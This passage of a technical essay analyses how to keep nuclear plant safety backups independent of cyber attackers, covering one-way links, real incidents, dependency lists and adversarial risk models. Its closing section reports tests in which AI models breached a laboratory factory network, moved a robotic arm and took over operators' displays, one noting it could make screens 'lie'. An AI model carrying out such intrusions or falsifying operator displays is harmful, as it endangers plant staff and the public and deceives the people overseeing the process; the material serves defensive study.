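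Even a backup built from simple circuits needs a rule for which command takes priority when it and the protection system conflict. The UK EPR's hardwired backup has a lower safety class than its protection system. If priority followed safety class, an attacker who controlled the protection system could hold a valve shut while the backup was signalling it to open. An accidental failure that stopped the protection system from sending commands would not cause this conflict, so a test with that system switched off would not reveal it.

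One solution is to give priority to the command in the safe direction, whichever system sends it. This works for a reactor trip, where either system should be able to open a breaker and neither should be able to hold it closed. It does not work for a valve that must open in one accident and close in another. For such a valve, operators could have a key switch that physically disconnects the computers' command wires, but anyone who obtained the key could disconnect a working protection system.

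Even correct priority logic cannot move a jammed valve or breaker. Unlike the AP1000's backup, the UK EPR's hardwired backup relies on the main trip breakers, so it could fail if their mechanisms jammed. Both designs also depend on the control rods falling into the core.

### How a one-way link works

A common one-way link uses an optical fibre with only a light source at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. No software on either side can send data back, because the link lacks the hardware to do it. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, can also block incoming data, but an attacker may be able to change its settings.

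The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it may number its messages and send each one several times. If the link loses 1 per cent of messages at random, sending each three times cuts the loss to one in a million. Many ordinary network programs wait for a reply, so computers at each end of the link have to supply the missing responses.

Plants usually group their computers into security levels. The protection system belongs in the most protected level, followed by the systems that run the rest of the plant, and then the business network. One-way links at the inner boundaries carry data only outwards, so office staff can see reactor data but cannot send commands. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says it is usual British practice for safety systems to communicate only outwards. The original UK EPR design departed from this practice by letting less important systems send data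 to more important ones. OODA Loop (2003) reported that NRC rules in the United States required safety systems either to be isolated or to only send data.

A 2008 accident at Hatch, a nuclear plant in Georgia, shows the danger of letting data into a control network. An engineer updated a computer on the business network that synchronised its data with a control network. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the update briefly reset the control data to zero, and the safety system shut down the reactor as if it were short of cooling water. A link that carried data only out of the control network would have blocked the reset.

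A one-way link does not stop data that people carry past it. Stuxnet probably reached Natanz on USB drives, and in 1992 a technician at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania, deliberately put a virus into its control system. A strict one-way link can increase the use of portable drives and maintenance laptops, because updates still have to be installed. The UK EPR's designers confirmed that the service unit would not be connected during operation. This keeps an infected unit from interfering while the plant runs, but any change it made during maintenance would remain.

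A one-way link can also carry false data. If an attacker controls the sending computer, people outside may see recorded readings instead of live ones, and they can't send a question back through the link to check them. An outward link can leak information that helps someone plan an attack.

### Davis-Besse and Browns Ferry

The NRC's *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) explains that the Slammer worm reached Davis-Besse in January 2003 through a consultant's separate line into the corporate network, which bypassed a company firewall that would have blocked it. The worm then spread to the plant network and produced so much traffic that computers could not communicate. Staff lost the safety display, and they also lost the plant's process computer for more than six hours.

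The NRC had warned owners about such connections in a February 2002 order. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also did not know about a software patch, released six months before the worm struck, that would have prevented the infection.

The Slammer worm did not affect the Ohio plant's control and protection functions. The safety display had an analogue backup that kept working, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). This is good evidence that a worm cannot infect equipment with no software. It is weaker evidence that such equipment would withstand a determined attacker, because the worm spread at random and nobody was trying to disable the analogue display.

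A link that carried data only from the plant network to the corporate network would probably have kept the worm out, provided there was no other way in. An unfiltered one-way link in the other direction could have let it through, because the worm needed only one short message, and no reply, to infect a vulnerable machine. Instead of a one-way link, the owner installed a firewall between the two networks and required staff to document every external connection.

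Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, had a similar problem in August 2006 without any intruder. The controllers for both of Unit 3's recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core, stopped responding, and operators had to shut down the reactor by hand. The NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) attributes the failure to excessive traffic on the network the controllers shared. A controller for the plant's water-treatment equipment failed at the same time, but the owner could not determine whether it had caused the traffic or failed because of it.

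In a letter to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) said it was confident that the incident was not a cyber attack, because the control network was physically and electrically separate from outside networks. The Commission never conclusively identified the source of the traffic. The pumps were not safety equipment, and all the safety systems worked as designed.

A one-way link at the edge of the network would not have helped, because the traffic came from inside. The owner disconnected the pump controllers before restarting the reactor, and its longer-term fix included a firewall for each unit's controllers. An intruder already inside the network might be able to stop both controllers without breaking into either. A main system and a backup that shared a network could both fail this way, even if they had different processors and programs.

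### The case for non-digital backups

In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig (2014) examined how the United States could live with insecure computers. One recommendation, as Langner's firm summarises it, was to sacrifice some of the benefits of digital systems to make key ones more secure. In later slides, Danzig (2015) advised assuming that critical systems are vulnerable, keeping them lean, and adding separate subsystems that use analogue equipment and people.

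Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* gives companies a method based on a similar assumption, that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out how an attacker could sabotage them, and change the design to prevent the worst results. Laboratory staff told Industrial Cyber that some solutions add analogue or manual controls that can physically interrupt a sabotaged process. For example, a mechanical relief valve could limit the pressure in a tank whatever its computer commanded.

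Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, liked much of the CCE method but was disappointed that reducing consequences was not its main purpose. His criticism is fair, because if a capable attacker will get in anyway, a plant should prioritize measures that limit the damage.

Cost is the most obvious objection to non-digital backups. A second system needs its own design, approval, spare parts and testing, whereas commercial software can save plants considerable money. The cost is easier to justify if the backup performs only the few functions needed to reach a safe state. A small backup also has fewer connections for an attacker to exploit.

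Obsolescence is a problem for digital equipment as well as for old relays and circuit boards. One of the UK EPR's computer platforms was becoming obsolete while the regulator was still assessing the design. A plant can store spare relays or commission new boards from the original drawings, though it has to control who makes and tests them.

Lost skills may be harder to replace. Engineers trained on software may have little experience tracing faults through relay logic, and operators who always use screens may be slow with a panel of switches. Regular drills would help, but a plant with few specialists could come to depend on one or two people, whom an attacker might target.

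Digital systems can also check themselves continuously. In the earlier example, a backup tested monthly was out of action about 0.4 per cent of the time because of hidden faults. If automatic checks found 90 per cent of those faults immediately, and repairs were quick, that would fall to about 0.04 per cent. A hardwired version without such checks would then be about ten times as likely to fail when needed.

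Automatic checks do not always require software. The UK EPR's backup uses a clock signal to reveal failures during normal operation. Periodic tests are also meant to cover the whole channel, from the sensor or switch to the actuator. While the reactor is running, however, staff may have to block the final command, in which case the test cannot show that the actuator would move the valve.

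## Defining independence by what an attacker can reach

Nobody can reprogram a relay backup over a network, but a technician at the cabinet can rewire it, so whether the backup is independent of the main system depends on who is attacking. Safety engineers usually ask whether two channels share a source of faults. For attacks, a better test starts with the attacker's reach, meaning the people, tools, places, networks and suppliers the attacker can influence. Channels are independent with respect to a given attacker if nothing within that attacker's reach defeats them all.

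A test of independence that looks only for shared faults can reject sound designs and accept vulnerable ones. Any two channels at one plant share something, if only the site, so no plant could pass a strict version of it. Yet sharing does no harm if the attacker cannot reach what the channels share. Channels that share nothing can also fall to one attacker. If three unrelated suppliers each make one channel, an intelligence service that has infiltrated all three can defeat every channel.

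The reach test needs a list of what each channel depends on and a list of what the attacker can reach. An inspector crosses out every channel that depends on something the attacker can reach. If at least one channel is left, the channels are independent of that attacker.

### An example with three channels

Suppose a plant has three channels, any one of which can shut it down.

| Channel | Depends on |
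|---|---|
| Protection system | Vendor V1, network N, test equipment T, crew C |
| Hardwired backup | Vendor V2, crew C, room R |
| Manual panel | Display D, crew C, room R |

We assume that an attacker who controls any one of a channel's dependencies can defeat that channel. An attacker could defeat the manual panel, for example, by showing the operator false readings so that nobody uses the switch.

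The smallest defeating set is the smallest group of resources an attacker must control to defeat every channel. Here it is the maintenance crew alone, because all three channels depend on it. An attacker who cannot corrupt the crew needs at least two resources: the room, which gives access to the backup and the panel, and any one of V1, N or T. An attacker who cannot control the room either needs three: V2, D and any one of V1, N or T.

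| What the attacker can reach | Protection system | Hardwired backup | Manual panel | Independent of this attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, display not networked | Defeated | Works | Works | Yes |
| Networks, display networked | Defeated | Works | Defeated | Yes |
| Both vendors | Defeated | Defeated | Works | Yes |
| The room | Works | Defeated | Defeated | Yes |
| The room and the network | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated | No |
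| The crew | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated | No |

The same plant is independent against an attacker who can act only through networks but not against one who controls the crew. A safety report that calls the backup "independent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker.

The test covers only attacks that block a shutdown, not those that cause false trips.

### Listing failures instead of counting them

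Computer scientists faced a similar problem with groups of computers that must keep working when some fail. They traditionally assumed that at most t of n computers would fail at once. Junqueira and Marzullo explain in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures* that an engineer can choose t to meet a reliability target, but that this works best when the computers are equally reliable and fail independently. Verissimo, Correia and colleagues warn in *Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation* that assuming such a limit is risky when an attacker can cause several failures at once.

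Three frameworks replace the count with a list of what can fail together. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer introduced adversary structures in 1997 for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. An adversary structure lists every group of parties that could cheat together without breaking the system's security. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, restates the main result for parties that may cheat in any way. Any calculation can be made secure if no three groups on the list together include all the parties, and otherwise some calculations cannot. The condition is easier to meet for a plant that any single channel can shut down, because it only requires that no one group include every channel.

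An adversary structure can also describe alternative attacks. Suppose an attacker has enough people to get into either the room or the network, but not both. The example plant would fail the test if the owner used a single list of everything within reach, because that list would include both the room and the network. If the owner checks each alternative separately, they find that at least one channel always works. They have to check every alternative because, as Fitzi and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which group the attacker will corrupt, and often nobody knows afterwards.

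The same paper distinguishes parties the attacker controls from those the attacker can only spy on. This distinction is also useful for a plant, because an attacker who can read the maintenance schedule but not change it cannot use it to disable a channel, but can use it to choose a better time to attack.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, studied data copied across several servers. Their fail-prone system lists only the largest groups of servers that might fail together, since these already include the smaller ones. Servers might belong to the same group because they are close together, have the same administrator, or use the same hardware and software. A plant's owner can write such a list by going through the plant's shared locations, staff and products one at a time.

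Junqueira and Marzullo start from the channels that keep working. A core is a minimal group in which at least one member always works, and a survivor set is a minimal group that includes a member of every core. In one of their examples, two reliable computers are at separate sites, and four less reliable ones share a room and a manager. A core consists of the two reliable computers and any one of the four. Adding a second computer from the shared room does not help, because it would fail along with the first.

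Cores can also show which channels are worth having. Suppose the example plant's owner is worried about only two attackers. One can reach every network, including the panel's display, and so defeats the protection system and the panel. The other can get into the room and so defeats the backup and the panel. The only core is the protection system and the backup, so the panel adds nothing against either attacker. Counting failures would hide this, because if the owner knew only that at most two of three channels fail, the plant would seem to need all three.

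Listing which components can fail together can also reduce the equipment needed. Junqueira and Marzullo describe five computers that must agree on a value even if faulty ones send false messages. Either of two particular computers may fail alone, or any two of the other three may fail together. An engineer who knew only that up to two computers could fail would need seven, but five are enough if the engineer has the list of possible failures.

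Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring show in *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models* that the three frameworks are equivalent, so an owner can use whichever is most convenient. For example, if only the channels in a survivor set still work, the failed channels form one of the largest groups that can fail together. However, Junqueira and Marzullo did not focus on malicious behaviour, and they treat a group as safe if the chance of all its members failing is negligible. Against an attacker, the owner has to ask instead whether anyone could reach every channel in the group.

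### Building the dependency list

Schneider recommends deciding on the threats before designing defences, and the same order works here. His draft chapter lists threats ranging from people who blunder into a system to states trying to overthrow a government. A plant owner could start with a few attackers, such as an outsider on the networks, a technician, an employee of one supplier, and a state that can combine all three, and write down what each can reach.

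The owner then lists each channel's dependencies:

1. Follow the channel from sensor to actuator, or from display to operator's switch, and record every component, power supply, network and room.
2. For each component, record who designs, makes, programs, calibrates, tests, repairs and stores it, and what tools they use.
3. Repeat the second step for those suppliers and tools. A controller depends on its vendor, for instance, and the vendor may depend on a compiler from another company.
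4. Stop following a branch when it leads to something already on the list, or to something that the owner assumes none of the chosen attackers can reach. Record that assumption so that a reviewer can challenge it.

Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006), in *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*, offer a useful checklist for the second and third steps, which includes application software, administrators, locations, operating systems and bought-in software such as databases, compilers and libraries. They also count the suitable alternatives for each item. If only one kind of test equipment can do a job, every channel that needs the job done depends on that equipment's maker.

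Some dependencies work in only one direction. Warns and colleagues give the example of a server that sends programs to its clients. An attacker who controls the server can take over the clients, but controlling a client may not give access to the server. In a plant, the engineering workstation that loads software into the protection system has a similar role. The owner should therefore record which resources give control of which others, and follow these links to work out everything each attacker can reach.

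One such link can change the result. Suppose vendor V1 also runs the computer that issues the crew's work instructions. An attacker inside V1 could then send false instructions for all three channels, so V1 alone would also be a smallest defeating set. In the table, the manual panel survived an attack through both vendors, but with this link it would not.

The owner should list the crew as one resource only if one person in it can tamper with every channel, or if the attacker can influence the crew as a whole. If each channel has its own technicians, the owner should list them individually, along with the supervisor who directs them all.

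Junqueira and Marzullo note that finding the smallest core can be impractically slow for large systems, but a plant with a few channels is easier to analyse. If an attacker can defeat a channel by controlling any one of its dependencies, the smallest defeating set has no more members than there are channels, because one dependency from each is enough. With three channels and 100 resources, a computer needs to check at most 166,750 combinations.

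The finished list would also help an attacker. In one of Malkhi and Reiter's designs, users of the servers do not need to know which groups might fail together, partly because that information could guide an attack. A plant should likewise limit who can read its dependency list, although the inspectors who check it need access.

### Fault trees and attack trees

Nuclear plants already have much of the information for such a list. According to Clark and Rowland, every US nuclear plant has a risk model, built from fault trees and event trees, that covers equipment failures, operator actions and shared support systems. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, such as "no channel shuts down the reactor", and works back to the failures that could cause it. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the outcome but would not if any one of them were removed.

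A fault tree for the example plant would join the three channel failures with "and", and each channel's dependencies with "or". Its minimal cut sets would be the seven combinations described earlier, from the crew alone to the groups of three. The two methods therefore share the same logic but use the results differently.

Risk analysts give each failure a probability and often discard very unlikely cut sets. If V2, D and N each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, all three fail together once in a billion, and an analyst might reasonably ignore the combination. But an attacker who can reach all three could make them fail together deliberately. An ordinary fault tree may also list crew mistakes as a separate event for each channel, and so not show that one technician could disable all three on purpose.

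An owner can reuse the fault tree by replacing each failure with the resources that would let an attacker cause it, then recalculating the cut sets and keeping even the improbable ones. This would still miss any attack that the plant's risk model leaves out.

The target sets in the NRC's security rules are closer to defeating sets, because the rules assume a deliberate attack. But a target set consists of equipment and operator actions, while a defeating set consists of whatever gives an attacker control over them. In the example, the target set would contain three channels but the smallest defeating set contains only one crew, so counting the channels would overstate the protection.

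An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it. One branch for the example plant might be "control the crew", with bribery, blackmail and false work instructions beneath it. The analyst can add the cost or difficulty of each method, which helps when an attacker can choose among several paths. However, the tree contains only the methods somebody has thought of. An entry in a dependency list records that control of the crew is enough, however the attacker gets it, so a new method does not make the entry wrong, although it may bring more of the list within an attacker's reach.

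### Dependencies missing from the list

The main objection to this approach is that the most dangerous dependency may be one that nobody listed. Warns and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out failures that can happen, a system may fail "even if proven to be correct". For example, a list based on the official network design would probably have omitted the consultant's line through which the worm entered Davis-Besse.

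This is a serious weakness, but only when the test finds that the channels are independent of an attacker, because one newly discovered dependency may be enough to change that result. A finding that the crew can defeat all three channels will stand whatever other dependencies are discovered later, since adding a dependency can only make the channels easier to defeat. The method is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at certifying that a plant has none.

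The owner can reduce the risk by concentrating on one simple channel, because showing that the channels are independent of an attacker requires a complete list for only one channel that the attacker cannot reach. Verissimo and colleagues use a similar idea in computer networks, where a trusted part performs a few crucial steps while the rest may be compromised. They recommend keeping the trusted part small and simple so that engineers can verify how it behaves. A backup with 50 relays is a better candidate than a protection system with millions of lines of code, although the owner still has to trace who supplies and maintains the relays.

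Requiring two channels to survive each attack gives some margin in case a dependency is unlisted. When the example plant's display is not networked, an attacker confined to networks leaves both the backup and the panel working, and could not defeat the plant through a single unlisted connection to just one of them. When the display is networked, only the backup is left, so one unlisted connection to it would be enough to defeat the plant. The margin does not help if an unlisted dependency affects both surviving channels.

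Two teams could also compile the list separately and compare results. Suppose one team finds 40 dependencies, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Together they have found 46. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the dependencies, there are about 50 in total, so about four are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the dependencies that are hardest to see.

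Staff could find other gaps by disconnecting the network while the plant is shut down and checking whether the backup still works. This test would expose a forgotten connection that the backup needs, but it would miss one that the backup doesn't need and an intruder could still use. Inspectors would have to find those connections by tracing the cables and looking for unexpected signals.

An owner could instead be cautious and assume that all channels share an unknown dependency, but then every plant would fail the test, and the result wouldn't help anyone choose between designs. A reviewer looking for shared faults can miss one just as easily as a shared dependency. A written list of dependencies at least lets someone else find what was left out. The list needs regular updating, because suppliers merge, technicians change jobs, and an attacker may create a new dependency after the inspection.

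## Estimating risk from an attacker who adapts

A list of dependencies shows which attackers could defeat all of a plant's channels, but an owner with a limited budget must also decide which weakness to fix first. For accidents, analysts multiply the chance of each event by the harm it would do and start with the largest result. This method can fail badly against attacks, because the attacker may respond to whatever the owner fixes.

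### Three attack paths

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has three ways to defeat a plant's protection and can try only one. The first succeeds with probability 0.20, the second with 0.03 and the third with 0.05. An analyst who knows nothing about the attacker might treat the three as equally likely to be tried and estimate the risk as their average, about 0.093. The owner can afford to block one of the three ways.

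| Path closed | Risk if the attacker picks each path equally often | Risk if the attacker picks the best open path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.077 | 0.20 |

Closing the second path gains the owner nothing against an attacker who knows the odds, because that attacker would have taken the first path anyway. The average risk appears to fall by about a tenth, from 0.093 to 0.083, but the lower figure assumes that the attacker still makes a third of all attempts on the closed path. If the attacker chose equally between the two open paths instead, the average would rise to 0.125.

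Closing the first path is the best choice by either method, so an owner who can afford to close it can rely on either one. If it is too expensive to close, the average can mislead, because closing the other two paths would cut it to 0.067 but still leave a well-informed attacker with a 0.20 chance of success.

### What the attacker knows

Analysts of terrorism often use this formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success if attacked) × consequences

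Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the probability of an attack may depend on the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attack in the middle then becomes the most likely. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the experts ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate. Methods such as the beta-factor model can rely on past failure rates because wear in a relay does not depend on the analysis.

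Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do research too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from its success to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

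Plan B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis recommends defending heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would not, and the attacker would then switch to A. The expected number of deaths depends on what the attacker can learn:

| What the attacker can find out | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
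|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both would work. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can compare the worst figure in each column and choose the defence whose worst figure is lower. Here, that means defending lightly against both. This is a simple case of robust optimisation, which Brown and Cox recommend when the defender can narrow the attack probabilities only to a set of possible values.

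They also suggest that a better-informed attacker can be less of a threat, because research may show that neither plan would work. In the example, an attacker who can learn nothing is certain to attack and has a 60 per cent chance of success. If the attacker can research both plans, the chance of an attack falls to 72 per cent, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises to 72 per cent.

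Past data can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invent a record in which attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent. A defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But suppose that elite teams had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary teams most of the B attacks:

| Team | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
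|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Combined | 46% | 11% |

Type B is the easier attack for both kinds of team. Strengthening the defences against type A could therefore push the elite teams towards type B, where they do best. The attackers know who carried out each attack, but the defender may not.

### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

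This disagreement has a direct link to nuclear safety. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might use, and credited reactor safety studies as the basis for its method. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, its contractor, Battelle, called the method "a direct extension of PRA [probabilistic risk assessment] as used in nuclear power plants".

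The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack. The tree had 17 stages, including the choice of target and whether the authorities intervened in time. Experts supplied a probability for every branch, including the terrorists' decisions. The tree therefore treated the terrorists' choice of target the way a reactor study treats a pump that may fail to start.

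DHS had asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body separate from the nuclear regulator with the same initials, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was highly critical. It objected mainly that experts had supplied the probabilities of terrorists' decisions, which the analysis should have produced. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than they had thought, the tree would still give terrorists the same probability of choosing it. The probabilities also did not account for terrorists watching US defences and changing their plans.

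Some of the assessment's other flaws would also have mattered in a study of accidents. One was its formula for the expected number of attacks. If terrorists evade capture after each attack with probability λ, the expected number, counting the first attack, is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The National Research Council found that the assessment's formula gave 1.25 and that Battelle's revised version gave 91. Even the right formula assumes that the authorities learn nothing from one attack that would help them stop the next. The Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

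DHS had seven risk experts polled on whether event trees and probabilistic methods are useful for assessing terrorism risk. Five agreed that they are, and the two with reservations wanted to add other methods rather than abandon these. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment because the experts were not necessarily familiar with it.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) gave the fullest defence of estimating attack probabilities. They accept that terrorists adapt, but argue that analysts can estimate the probabilities for the present defences and revise them when the defences change. They doubt that a model in which terrorists always make their best choice is necessarily more realistic, since terrorists may not know about a new defence or may not react to it. They also argue that analysts should use intelligence agencies' information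 about terrorists' intentions.

Ezell and colleagues add that numbers can prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour, while the State Department had assumed they were much lower. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

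This is a good argument for stating beliefs as numbers, but it doesn't make the beliefs accurate. Brown and Cox (2011), replying to Ezell in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, object that analysts cannot base a probability on something only the attacker knows. They also cite Philip Tetlock's research, which they read as showing that experts predict political events and conflicts slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell had complained that nobody had shown Brown and Cox's own methods would work on problems of realistic size. They answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but it doesn't show how often the standard formula fails in practice or whether the alternatives do better.

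Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides accept that attack probabilities can change when the defences do, and Ezell and colleagues call reassessing them "important and necessary". A plant owner comparing backups therefore needs to estimate the attack probabilities again for each design. Using one set of estimates for every design would repeat the mistake of the analyst who credited the closed second path with a tenth of the risk.

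### Planning against the attacker's best reply

Defender-attacker models avoid attack probabilities altogether. The defender moves first, and the attacker sees the result and chooses the most damaging attack still available. If d is a defence and a is an attack, the defender solves:

min over d of [ max over a of damage(d, a) ]

In the three-path example, the analyst first finds the attacker's best option against each defence, shown in the last column of the table, and then picks the defence with the lowest figure. That defence is closing the first path, which leaves a risk of 0.05.

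A defender-attacker-defender model adds the defender's response after the attack, m, which reduces the damage:

min over d of { max over a of [ min over m of damage(d, a, m) ] }

The defender can use only equipment and skills already in place when the attack comes, so the first and last steps depend on each other. Suppose that, instead of closing the first path, the owner installs a manual shutdown that would stop 80 per cent of otherwise successful attacks by that path. The attacker's chance of success on the first path falls from 0.20 to 0.04, and the third path becomes the best option, with a 0.05 chance. The manual shutdown is therefore as good as closing the first path, as long as an attacker using that path cannot also disable it. Spending more on the first path would bring no further benefit, because the attacker would now choose the third.

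*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) applies both kinds of model to examples including the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, border patrols at Yuma, Arizona, and an electricity transmission system. According to the National Research Council, members of the same group had developed more than a hundred prototype applications by 2008.

These models can include practical limits, such as the defender's budget and the attacker's money and technology. They also look at the whole system. Brown and Cox note that what matters in a power grid is whether an attack could cause a blackout, not whether it hits a particular substation. Similarly, losing one safety channel matters much less if another can still shut down the reactor.

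The main weakness is the assumption that the attacker sees every defence and always makes the best choice. The National Research Council calls this very conservative but considers it good management. The assumption could still lead an owner to spend heavily on defending against an attack that no attacker has thought of, and it leaves out the protection from defences that the attacker doesn't know about.

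### Modelling an uncertain attacker

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, is a compromise between the two approaches. The defender models the attacker's decision but admits to being unsure of what the attacker wants and believes. For each possible defence, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The defender describes the attacker's choice from the attacker's point of view, including the options, their costs, their chances of success and the value of succeeding.
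2. The defender does not know these quantities, so gives each a range of possible values with probabilities.
3. A computer draws one value for each quantity at random, works out which attack would then seem best to the attacker, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which the attacker chooses a path is the estimated probability of an attack by that path.
4. The defender combines these probabilities with the defender's own estimates of success and damage to get the risk.

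The defender then chooses the defence with the lowest risk, after allowing for cost. This approach makes attack probabilities an output of the analysis, as the National Research Council demanded. It can also use the intelligence that Ezell and colleagues want to include, treating it as evidence about the attacker's aims and beliefs.

The three-path example can be worked out by hand. Suppose the first path depends on a hidden weakness. An attacker who knows of the weakness puts the chance of success on that path at 0.20. An attacker who doesn't know of it puts the chance at 0.02, and so prefers the third path, or the second if the third is closed. The owner is unsure which kind of attacker the plant faces.

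| Chance that the attacker knows of the weakness | Close the first path | Close the second path | Close the third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the attacker definitely doesn't know about the weakness, closing the third path is best, because the attacker would never have tried the first. Closing the first path becomes better once the chance that the attacker knows exceeds about 12 per cent. Wrongly closing the first path adds at most 0.02 to the risk, while wrongly closing the third adds up to 0.15. So the owner should probably close the first path unless there is strong evidence that the weakness is still secret.

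These figures assume that the attacker can see which path the owner has closed. If the owner closed the first path secretly, an attacker who knew of the old weakness would waste the attempt on it. With a 50 per cent chance of facing such an attacker, the risk would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. But an attacker who acts only when success is likely might give up after learning that the path was closed. Whether the owner should announce the change therefore depends partly on the attacker's goals and tolerance for risk.

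The attacker may also try to predict what the owner will do, the owner may try to anticipate that prediction, and so on. Analysts have to stop somewhere, usually after one or two rounds, and the risk estimate can depend on where they stop.

### What the models need

The attacker's aims are the hardest input to specify. Defender-attacker models usually assume that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise. The National Research Council found some support for this in a captured al-Qaeda training manual. The Council adds that if the attacker wants something else, the defender does better than the model predicts.

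That reassurance applies only to the kind of harm the defender chose to measure. For example, buying the main system and the backup from different companies makes it harder for an attacker to block a shutdown but easier to force one. A defender whose model counts only blocked shutdowns would choose two suppliers, even if the attacker's aim was to stop the plant from producing electricity. Terrorists sometimes publish their aims, but a hostile state may hide them, and even an AI system's developers may not know its aims.

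The models also require a success probability for each path, but it often doesn't have to be exact. If the first path really is the easiest, closing it leaves a well-informed attacker with the lowest chance of success, whether that path's success probability is 0.20 or 0.10. Brown and Cox point out that a more precise estimate is worthless if it would not change the decision. An owner can vary each estimate and spend money on improving only those that change the preferred defence.

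Overlooking a path is more serious. If the analysis missed a fourth path with a 0.15 chance of success, closing the first path would leave a risk of 0.15 rather than 0.05. The National Research Council recommends red teams, groups who play the attackers, as a fairly cheap way to find what planners have overlooked. It warns that red teams reveal weaknesses but do not directly show how to divide money between defences.

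None of the applications described here involves a nuclear control system. The closest is the electricity transmission system, where the damage is lost power and operators can often reroute the supply. In a reactor, the damage depends on which channels fail, in what order, and how long the core goes without cooling. A plant's existing risk model could provide much of this information, and a dependency list could provide many of the attacker's options. The analyst would still have to estimate how likely an attacker is to gain control of each item on the list, and plants have very little data for that.

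## What AI adds as an attacker and as a shared dependency

Plants have little data on how easily an attacker could gain control of what their safety channels depend on. In 2026, several companies and a government institute published tests of AI systems attacking industrial networks. These tests help fill the gap, although none involved a nuclear safety system. AI can also weaken a plant without attacking it, because the companies that build the main system and the backup may both rely on the same AI model.

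### Tests on industrial equipment

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, published results on 6 October from a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The factory had real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm, on a network divided into office, intermediate and production zones. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the firm used two leading AI models, which it did not name. It gave them the networks' boundaries and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. A person had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect.

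Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* reports that the models met all eight objectives. One model took just over 16 minutes to get through the factory's outer defences and start acting on the control network. In another test, a model moved the robotic arm.

The most useful finding for backup design is that a gateway in the software operators use to monitor and control the plant already had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had found. Anyone who controlled the gateway could both command those controllers and change what operators saw. The gateway alone would therefore be a smallest defeating set for any group of channels that all relied on those controllers or screens.

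One model also took over the control room's display, after editing the wrong version. It noted that it could make the screens "lie", but Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred this, and that no real operator was deceived by false measurements. Outside the laboratory, the FBI found manipulated data on operators' screens in intrusions into US government facilities, water systems and energy sites since at least March 2026, according to Help Net Security.

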